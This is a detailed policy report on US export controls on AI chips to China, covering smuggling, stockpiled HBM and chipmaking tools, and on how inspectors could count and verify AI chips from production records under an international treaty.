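Earlier, in 2019, the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of EUV machines to China. In 2020 it extended its controls to any company that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

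| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | New performance limits cover chips that Nvidia had modified to stay under the old ones |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more tools, and restrictions on 140 more Chinese organisations |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks for foundries, and a worldwide licensing scheme (the AI Diffusion Rule) that the next administration did not enforce |
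| April to August 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip needs a licence, and BIS then approves sales for 15% of the proceeds |
| Early 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 |
| 19 November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed a licence to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement weeks later, in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. The United States had the legal authority to restrict the software, but American factories needed magnets whose export China controlled.

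Congress may soon make the rules harder to reverse. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three measures into the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill by 5 December. Faisal (2026) describes the three measures in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

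- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require tracking or inventory checks for AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

### Finished chips, sold and rented

The controls have nearly ended Nvidia's legal sales to China. The company no longer sells licensed H200s there, and last quarter it sold China $2.4 billion of less advanced chips, about 2% of its revenue. But legal sales are only one way to get computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, a practice the earlier rules did not clearly prevent.

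BIS (2026) says the November rule should stop companies from using rented computing to get around the limits on shipments. A seller now needs a licence for chips it knows will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed (in trillions of operations a second) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that work together as one. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

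The rule therefore depends on knowing who uses a chip as well as where it is. The Chip Security Act deals mainly with location. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. It could choose from several methods, including location checks and inspections. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill specifies only "periodic" inspections, and an operator that knows the date can move smuggled chips out beforehand.

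A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost at under $1 million for new firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers.

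CSIS also sets out the objections to the location check. Artificial delays can't fool it into placing a Shanghai chip in Singapore, despite critics' concerns about such delays, because a delay only makes a chip look farther away. Two other objections are stronger. Many data centres have no outside connection, and cloud companies leave some chips switched off, so a chip's failure to respond doesn't prove that it was smuggled. A Chinese military contractor could also be using a chip that really is in Singapore.

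Nvidia has started some tracking without waiting for the law. On 30 November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

The 2020 rule should have kept TSMC's dies out of Huawei's AI chips. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. According to Epoch AI, a later teardown of the newer Ascend 910C also revealed TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

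*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies, while CSIS puts the number at more than 2 million. The value of the wafers, which Epoch AI puts at about $500 million, allows a rough check. At an assumed $10,000 each, that would buy 50,000 wafers, so 2.9 million dies would require 58 working dies per wafer. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, which implies that 72% of them worked. The higher estimate is therefore plausible.

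TSMC's dies alone could have supplied all the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs with two. Those chips needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

This accounting failure occurred at a link in the supply chain that should be easy to count. TSMC would have known how many wafers it had processed and who had ordered them, but it could not have told from this who would end up with the dies. Checking TSMC's total output would not have helped much either, because 50,000 wafers is less than a tenth of what its 5 nm lines alone made in the last quarter of 2025. Comparing the chips shipped to each customer with the products that customer sold would have had a better chance of exposing the problem, because millions of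 large dies with no matching product would have stood out. TSMC made this kind of comparison during the 2021 shortage.

Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list, or they can show in certain other ways that it falls outside the controls. Under the original rule, one of these ways was for the packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their ultimate parent companies have their headquarters. A foundry therefore has to check the chip's designer, the designer's owner and the finished product, as well as the company that pays.

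These checks cover new orders, and other parts may still get through. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that TSMC was still unknowingly making network switches and server processors for Huawei, though they did not say how many.

### Memory bought before the deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. The controls were meant to restrict China's supply, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Buyers had expected the rule for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in all. Samsung supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

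Those 7 million stacks could have supplied about 700,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, if each chip used eight stacks and 20% of the packages failed. That is more 910Cs than Huawei shipped in 2025. Japan similarly gave South Korean chipmakers time to prepare in 2019, when it kept licensing photoresist exports.

A material balance shows how long the memory lasted. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. From late 2024 to the end of 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. With a fifth of packages failing, the stock left at the start of 2026 was

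10.4 − (0.30 × 4 + 0.61 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 2.8 million stacks

That is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises the figure to 430,000 because smuggled memory replaced some of the stock in 2025, and it expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had little effect on output in its first year, because most of its effect comes after the stockpiled HBM runs out. Epoch AI now considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. An immediate ban would have made it the main limit a year or more earlier.

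### Chipmaking tools

Whether the controls on chipmaking tools have worked depends on the aim used to judge them. McGuire (2025) explains in *Protecting the Foundation* that the Biden administration wanted to deny and degrade China's ability to make any advanced chips, which American rules define as logic chips of 16 or 14 nm and below. By that standard the controls failed, because China's largest foundry, SMIC, mass-produces 7 nm chips. But the ban on EUV machines has held, so SMIC has to use older lithography machines and make its finest patterns in several exposures, which takes longer and ruins more dies. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used in Nvidia's Rubin chips.

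Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The EUV ban has lasted much longer than the other cuts, partly because China had no stock of machines. The Dutch government acted before any Chinese fab had received one.

Chinese fabs did stock up on other tools. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules about six months late or not at all, and Chinese buyers rushed to place orders before they did. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their rules, about five times the notice that Samsung's customers had. Toolmakers can't raise output as quickly as Samsung could ship memory from its warehouses, but 150 days is still long enough for Chinese buyers to receive machines they have already ordered.

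Servicing is harder to stockpile than equipment. American companies stopped maintaining equipment at China's advanced fabs, but ASML continued. McGuire, who worked on export controls in the White House, thinks China probably couldn't keep its older lithography machines running without ASML's help. If that is right, a ban on servicing would work faster than a ban on sales, because it would affect machines China already has. In negotiations over the MATCH Act, lawmakers softened a proposed servicing ban to a requirement for American permission.

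### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, almost the same as Patel and colleagues' 805,000. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, which matches a figure that the Wall Street Journal reported from Huawei's plans.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
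| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stocks and smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. They expected domestic HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000, close to Epoch AI's later estimate. The totals differ mainly because of the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. It uses slower memory, and Huawei intends it for the stage at which an AI model reads a user's prompt, when memory speed matters less. Huawei therefore partly avoided the HBM shortage by changing its product, which an estimate based only on HBM supplies would miss.

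Reports conflict on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. TrendForce cites a report that CXMT has begun small-scale production of the more advanced HBM3E and plans to expand it significantly in 2027. If CXMT made only samples in 2026, Huawei's total would fall to about 1.3 million.

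Counting chips makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei, and each is far more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Software probably widens the gap.

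Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, if it can get enough wafers from SMIC and enough HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, which would put China's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

The limit will probably shift over the next few years. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM:

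| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Its lead in computing power per gigabyte | Combined lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

In 2026 almost all of the gap comes from memory. By 2028 CXMT may be using 100,000 wafers a month for HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, partly due to the lack of EUV machines, will matter nearly as much as memory. The HBM control limits the number of chips in the short run, while the EUV ban limits their performance for longer.

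The forecast for 2028 is much less certain than the estimate for 2026, because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its next chips will have. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028, even in an optimistic scenario where China puts 18 times as many wafers into HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026.

### Slower progress and a second supply chain

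McGuire judges that the tool controls are "working—but not well enough". Besides the production estimates, some of the best evidence for this is Chinese behaviour. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during trade talks in 2025. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. The price of a 950PR also suggests scarcity, rising from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 later, according to TrendForce.

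Huawei's low output is weaker evidence that the export controls are working than it seems. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's chips freely, and Huawei might have sold fewer of its own. The controls' effect is better judged by China's total computing power, including imported, smuggled and rented chips, but nobody has a reliable figure for that.

Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to build its own supply chain. CSIS reports that Beijing has used them to justify large investments in domestic chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. The HBM ban also means that CXMT no longer has to compete with Samsung for Chinese customers. Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their share of the world market between 2020 and 2023, though only to 3.2%. McGuire thinks a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips.

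China is also investing in techniques that the controls barely cover. Huawei plans to make up for its lack of EUV machines by stacking logic dies, and most of the equipment for joining them is uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of this equipment, got about 27% of its sales from China in early 2025 and 45% by the end of the year. Huawei doesn't expect to use the method in its AI chips until 2030.

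It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused, because China had already set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. But the controls did give Chinese suppliers customers who could no longer buy better foreign products. A ban can hold back output for several years while speeding up the search for a replacement. Which effect matters more depends largely on timing. A government has more reason to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s if it thinks the next four years of AI development will be decisive than if it expects a longer contest.

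American companies have lost business too. US exports of chipmaking tools to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, though these figures leave out sales through other countries. Toolmakers in allied countries took over some of the orders.

The United States can also no longer track some of China's supply. When Chinese companies bought openly from Nvidia and Samsung, the sellers' records showed the amounts. Now Epoch AI has to infer the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and it calls the result highly speculative. One widely reported figure for Huawei's 2025 output was 200,000 chips, a quarter of the number estimated by both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues. As production moves to SMIC and CXMT, fewer records will be in countries where American officials can ask for them.

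Tracking requirements could add to the problem if they drive buyers away. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied. The rule on rented chips will require data centres that apply for licences to tell BIS about their Chinese customers, but if BIS refuses a licence, those customers will have more reason to use Huawei's chips in China, where BIS can't count them.

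## Counting AI chips from production records

Epoch AI could only infer how much memory smugglers had brought to Huawei, but an inspector with access to the factories could count AI chips directly as companies make them. Nobody has built a system for doing this, but researchers have proposed most of its parts. Together, these form a procedure for following each chip from the packaging plant to a data centre.

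A count at the factory also includes unsold chips, which a count based on revenue misses. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Earlier that year, it wrote off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after new export rules blocked their sale.

### From the plant to the data centre

The count starts with a list of plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the most important plants in the chip supply chain register with a central verifier. For AI chips, these would include at least the leading-edge fabs, the HBM makers and the packaging plants.

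*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that companies report how many chips they make, the chips' specifications and who buys them. It would use barcodes or radio tags to trace critical tools and components, including EUV machines, the masks that carry the pattern for each chip layer, and the equipment for making HBM and CoWoS packages. A list of a plant's tools limits how much production it can hide, because a plant with machines to package 10,000 wafers a month can't package 15,000.

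A smaller registry could come first. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover most new chips but leave gaps. AMD, for example, accounted for about 8.6% of CoWoS demand in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC could report how many chips it made for AMD, but nobody would report who bought them unless the buyer was one of the six.

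Companies and governments may file false reports. Baker argues that detailed reports are useful even then, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, Syria told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA noted the mismatch in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

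Next, each plant records what it receives. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a digital ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. An entry could still be false when it is first made, so inspectors would have to compare it with another company's records. TSMC both processes logic wafers and packages them, so its packaging records can't serve as an outside check. For most AI chips, the best outside check is the memory makers' record of the HBM stacks they shipped.

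The packaging plant then records how many packages it finished and how many it scrapped. Inspectors would check both numbers in the stock audits that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes for chip factories. They need to check scrap as carefully as finished chips, because a company could report working packages as failures and sell them secretly. Baker sees a similar risk when owners dispose of old chips, and would have inspectors watch the chips being destroyed.

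Each working package also needs a unique identifier before it leaves the plant. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cryptographic identifier that the manufacturer builds into the chip or links to its firmware. A printed serial number is not enough because anyone can copy it onto another chip. Storing a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip is more secure. The inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the register. But if a thief extracts the key, another chip can use it to pass the same test.

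Nvidia's H100 already has a private key, but it is unclear whether the key is safe from a well-equipped government. An alternative, the physical unclonable function, derives a chip's identity from tiny random differences between chips that a factory can't reproduce on purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that secure identities would take one to three years to introduce, given political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Most of the paper's time estimates are low-confidence.

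After packaging, a chip passes through test companies, board makers, server assemblers and often resellers. Belfield proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for the chip at each point. If the chip disappears, the last recorded holder must account for it, which gives every company a reason to check its customers. A factory count alone doesn't record who holds a chip after it is sold. The dies that reached Huawei, for example, had left TSMC in an ordinary sale to another company.

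Once the chips are in a data centre, inspectors can pick identities at random from the register and ask the operator to show them the matching chips. An operator who can't produce one might say that it has just moved to another site. Baker therefore suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum period before passing it on.

### Monitoring inside the factory

All these records could be consistent and still leave out chips that a fab never logged. Baker describes three ways to detect a fab that reports fewer chips than it makes: put instruments on its machines or power supply, check its purchases of materials, and monitor the site's gates.

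Gate monitoring has a precedent in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union watched a total of three current or former missile assembly plants on each other's territory. Thirty monitors lived near the plants. Large objects could leave only through a few gates, where the monitors measured them and, if necessary, X-rayed them. Sensors or cameras covered the rest of the perimeter. The monitors did not enter the plants, an arrangement that a chipmaker with secret processes would value.

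But missiles are much easier to monitor than chips. The missile monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. An AI chip fits in one hand, so monitors at a packaging plant would have to check every box and bag. Gate monitoring is therefore better suited to catching someone who removes a pallet of chips than someone who removes a few each day.

Instruments inside the plant could catch smaller thefts. The IAEA installs unattended item counters at some nuclear plants, and inspectors could put a similar counter at the end of each packaging line. They would have to protect the counters with seals and cameras and make sure the plant had no undeclared line. Baker suggests that they look for hidden rooms by comparing the building with floor plans filed by the company, as nuclear inspectors already do.

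Checking purchases is less useful for most materials than for HBM. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* questions whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. HBM is a finished component, and nearly all of it goes into AI chips, so a packaging plant that buys more than its reported output needs would need to explain the excess.

### How many chips could go missing

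For a packaging plant, the material balance is

unexplained packages = unfinished at the start + started − finished − scrapped − unfinished at the end

Suppose the world's packaging plants process 600,000 CoWoS wafers a year, with 15 packages on each wafer. They would start 9 million packages a year. These round numbers are illustrative, but both inputs are close to real figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers in 2025, about 59% of the supply, which implies a total of roughly 640,000. In Nvidia's film, one wafer holds 16 Blackwell packages.

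Not all of those packages would work. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of the process, and a lower one for CoWoS-L, the version Nvidia uses for Blackwell. Suppose the true yield is 97% but the companies report 95%. The difference is

9,000,000 × (0.97 − 0.95) = 180,000 packages

If inspectors can narrow the yield only to a range of two percentage points, 180,000 working chips could disappear without leaving a visible gap in the records. If the range is 95% to 99%, the number is 360,000.

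An independent count of HBM stacks reduces the number of packages that could go missing unnoticed. At eight stacks per package, 9 million packages need 72 million stacks, and the memory makers know how many they delivered. Each stack must end up in a finished package, in a scrapped one or in storage. If a company sells 180,000 working packages and reports them as scrap, 1.44 million memory stacks and 360,000 logic dies will be missing from its scrap. If inspectors can account for the stacks to within 0.5%, or 360,000 stacks, the number of packages that could go missing unnoticed falls from 180,000 to 45,000.

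Counting AI chips from production records works only if inspectors examine the scrap. A stolen package could be recorded as failed, and comparing HBM deliveries with the number of packages started would not reveal the theft, because stolen and failed packages use the same amount of memory. Inspectors could ask plants to keep their failed packages, then open a random sample to check for real dies and memory. Giving each logic die an identity when the fab tests the wafer would reduce the uncertainty further, because inspectors could then check whether the scrap contains the specific dies recorded as failed.

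The memory count is also more trustworthy when the memory maker and the packaging company answer to different governments. SK Hynix and Samsung are in South Korea and TSMC is in Taiwan, so companies in both places would usually have to cooperate to falsify both sets of records. In China, one government has authority over both CXMT and Huawei. Huawei's 950PR chip doesn't use HBM, so an HBM count would miss it.

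Even a rough balance based on public information can reveal a large diversion. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could match only 64% of the world's HBM sales to the four largest American chip designers. The remaining 36% was worth about $2.65 billion, too much for Epoch AI to dismiss as an error in its model. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before the American export controls took effect, and Samsung's deliveries to them that December could explain $1.3–1.7 billion of the gap. The unmatched share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

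Epoch AI warns against treating such a remainder as exact, because it can include inventory, purchases by smaller designers and timing errors. Inspectors with factory records would have less trouble with inventory and smaller designers, but timing would still matter. If packaging, assembly and testing take eight weeks, about 1.4 million of the 9 million packages are in process at any moment. A 2% error in counting them would create a false gap of 28,000 packages or hide a real one of that size.

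### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

The IAEA calls the equivalent difference at a nuclear plant "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, because each measurement is slightly off and some material stays in the pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

At a large plant, that test can be too weak. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, they could miss 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, by looking only at the accounts.

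Nuclear inspectors therefore don't depend on the accounts alone. They seal containers and install cameras so they don't have to remeasure material that nobody has touched. Baker reports that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year. Inspectors also use weight sensors and radiation detectors to guard against someone taking a little material from each of many cans or replacing real items with dummies. At a packaging plant, the equivalent tricks would be to remove a few good packages from each batch or fill the scrap bins with empty packages.

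Chips are easier for inspectors to count once they are packaged, because each one is a separate item. The IAEA already tracks assemblies of nuclear fuel rods by serial number. Packaged chips are more like these assemblies than like plutonium powder, so inspectors can find out whether a particular chip is missing without estimating a yield.

### The treaty limit of 16 chips

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits clusters outside monitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents, in memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total and a B300 has 288 GB, so five B300s would exceed the limit. The 45,000 packages that could go missing even with an HBM count would be enough for 9,000 clusters of five.

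The limit is this low to make secret training runs too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the point above which the draft bans training. With 45,000 chips running at the same speed, it would take about 16 hours.

A material balance based on totals can therefore reveal a large diversion, but it is far too imprecise to verify the limit of 16. Tracking chips by their individual identities could verify it, at least in principle, because every missing chip has an entry in the register and a last known holder.

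In practice the result depends on how many chips inspectors check. Baker gives a formula for the number of random checks needed to find at least one missing chip with probability *p*, when *M* of *N* registered chips are missing:

checks = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *M*/*N*)

The table applies it to a 90% chance of detection and a register of 20.2 million chips, the estimated number of frontier AI chips in the world.

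| Missing chips | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 464 |
| 10,000 | 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 46,500 |
| 16 | 2.9 million |

A few thousand checks would probably reveal a diversion large enough to fill a data centre, but inspectors would have to check about one chip in seven to detect a diversion of 16 chips. Checking that many by hand is impractical, but it might be possible if inspectors could check chips remotely using secure keys on the chips.

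Random checks also can't find a chip that was never registered. The counters and scrap inspections at the packaging plant have to catch these chips, because one that gets past them has no identity to look up later.

### Chips already in use

A register of new chips would leave out the millions that companies have already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner, but only about 3 million (15%) are in a known building. A government could find many of the rest by requiring known owners to report where their chips are.

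The other 4.5 million chips are harder to trace. About 1.1 million are in the estimate for China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Their figure is a judgement about what investigators could achieve, so the true number could be several times higher or lower.

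Inspectors could also search for the buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what is visible from outside with how long each group of chips would need for a training run of 10^24 operations, again at 40% of maximum speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time for the banned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a fairly small building | 3 days |
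| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months |

Satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Power records can't reliably identify data centres, because a constant load of 10 MW could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a hospital campus. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. These limits come from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

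By the table's estimates, 1,000 H100s in an ordinary-looking building could finish a banned training run in a month. Searching for buildings is therefore a poor substitute for tracing chips through owners, sales records and whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests moving the known chips into fewer data centres, where inspectors could watch them with cameras and their owners could keep using them remotely.

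If inspectors can track every new chip, they have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement begins, though a later start would leave more chips to find. The existing chips would also become less important each year. At the illustrative rate of 9 million new chips a year, registered chips would outnumber the existing 20.2 million in a little over two years, and would provide most of the computing power sooner because new chips are faster.

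### Secrecy and cost

Inspectors using a material balance need the figures that chipmakers guard most closely. Packaging yields would help a competitor estimate TSMC's costs, and AMD could learn from a list of deliveries how many chips Nvidia plans to sell. TSMC and Samsung withheld customer information from the voluntary American survey of 2021 with few consequences, but inspectors could not count chips under a treaty without such figures.

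Encryption could protect some of the confidential information in production records. A company could submit its records in encrypted form, which would prevent it from changing them later, and reveal only the entries that inspectors choose at random. Inspectors could then compare those entries with actual chip packages without seeing the whole customer list. They would still need the totals for each plant. Because so few companies make AI chips, a plant's total can reveal a lot about one company's business.

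Arms inspectors have worked under similar restrictions. Host countries escorted them throughout their visits, controlled where they went and supplied some of their equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Baker expects governments to accept less intrusion for AI because they give AI security lower priority than nuclear weapons, though this could change if AI's risks become more pressing.

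The disruption from inspections depends mainly on whether inspectors have to interrupt work. A full stock count at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks, and plants usually shut down for it. If every packaging plant in the example stopped for one week a year, the industry would lose about 173,000 packages, almost as many as could go undetected because of the two-point uncertainty in yield. Automatic counters and continuous records would therefore reduce output far less than an annual shutdown.

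Baker assumes that each check at a data centre takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, the 4,650 checks needed to detect 10,000 missing chips would take up about 0.006% of the computing time of 20.2 million chips. Looking for 16 missing chips in the same way would take up about 4%. Baker's own rough calculation is that interruptions would cost 0.006% of world economic output even if AI chips made up the whole economy, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. The calculation covers any stock from 600,000 to 600 billion chips, and Baker assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production. If they can't, the cost could be much higher.

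A treaty led by the United States and China would also have to settle who may enter the plants. China would be unlikely to accept a count of TSMC's output that only American inspectors had checked, while Taiwan would have obvious reasons to keep Chinese officials out. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a possible model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could let an international body inspect TSMC's plants without requiring China to recognise Taiwan as a state.

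## What the cases share and which links can support control

With Taiwan's consent, inspectors could count the chips that leave TSMC's plants. Limiting the supply of chips is harder because it requires authority over a supplier that buyers can't quickly replace. The seven disruptions since 2011 help identify those suppliers.

### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Supply lost | Time out | Stock cover | Substitution | Effect on output | Cause |
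|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku earthquake, 2011 | 25% of silicon wafers, up to 90% of BT resin, 20% of car microcontrollers | 7 weeks (resin) to 20 weeks (wafers) | 2–3 months of wafers, 2–4 weeks of resin | Other plants for wafers, very little for microcontrollers | Mild for most chips, severe for cars | Accident |
| Naka fire, 2021 | At most 30% of car microcontrollers | 14 weeks to full output | Almost none | At most a third of lost sales | About 7 weeks of one line's output | Accident |
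| Chip shortage, 2020–23 | Little, but demand for the scarcest chips rose by up to 17% | Years | Under 5 days | Little, with fabs over 90% full | Nearly 8 million cars in 2021 | Mostly demand |
| Process materials, 2019, 2022 and 2026 | 93% of South Korea's photoresist imports, half of purified neon, a third of helium | 5 weeks (photoresist) to over 7 months (helium) | Weeks to months | New producers, lower use, other buyers' helium | No reported fab closures | Policy and war |
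| Earthquakes, 2024–26 | Up to 90% of advanced logic, over 90% of new coating machines | Mostly days | Ample for so short a stop | Hardly needed | About a day of TSMC's production each time | Accident |
| AI chip shortage since 2023 | None, but demand outgrew supply | Over three years | Little | New packaging lines within two years, memory more slowly | Growing, but below demand | Demand |
| US controls on China since 2022 | EUV machines, most foreign HBM, the best AI chips | Years | None for EUV, over a year for HBM | Smuggling, renting, Chinese HBM, new designs | Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's computing power | Deliberate |

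The share of supply interrupted is a poor guide to the damage. The Hualien earthquake interrupted production at a company that makes 90% of the world's advanced logic chips, but the company lost about a day of production. The Naka fire hit a much smaller share of the microcontroller market and did more harm.

The gap from the shortfall rule, divided by stock cover, is a better guide to shortages. For silicon wafers in 2011, this ratio was between 0.3 and 0.5, and no general shortage followed. For BT resin it was roughly 1 to 2, and substrate makers ran somewhat short. After the Naka fire, the gap was 2.2 weeks and stock cover was about five days, if carmakers held as little as the American survey found later that year. That would make the ratio about 3, and chips were badly short.

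Helium is the exception. South Korea's ratio may have reached 1.8 by the end of July 2026, yet no large fab is known to have closed, because new suppliers and helium from other users made up the shortfall. Designers of AI chips can't make up a shortage of HBM or CoWoS in these ways.

Spare capacity mattered as much as technical ability. After the Naka fire and in both shortages, the companies best able to help were already busy.

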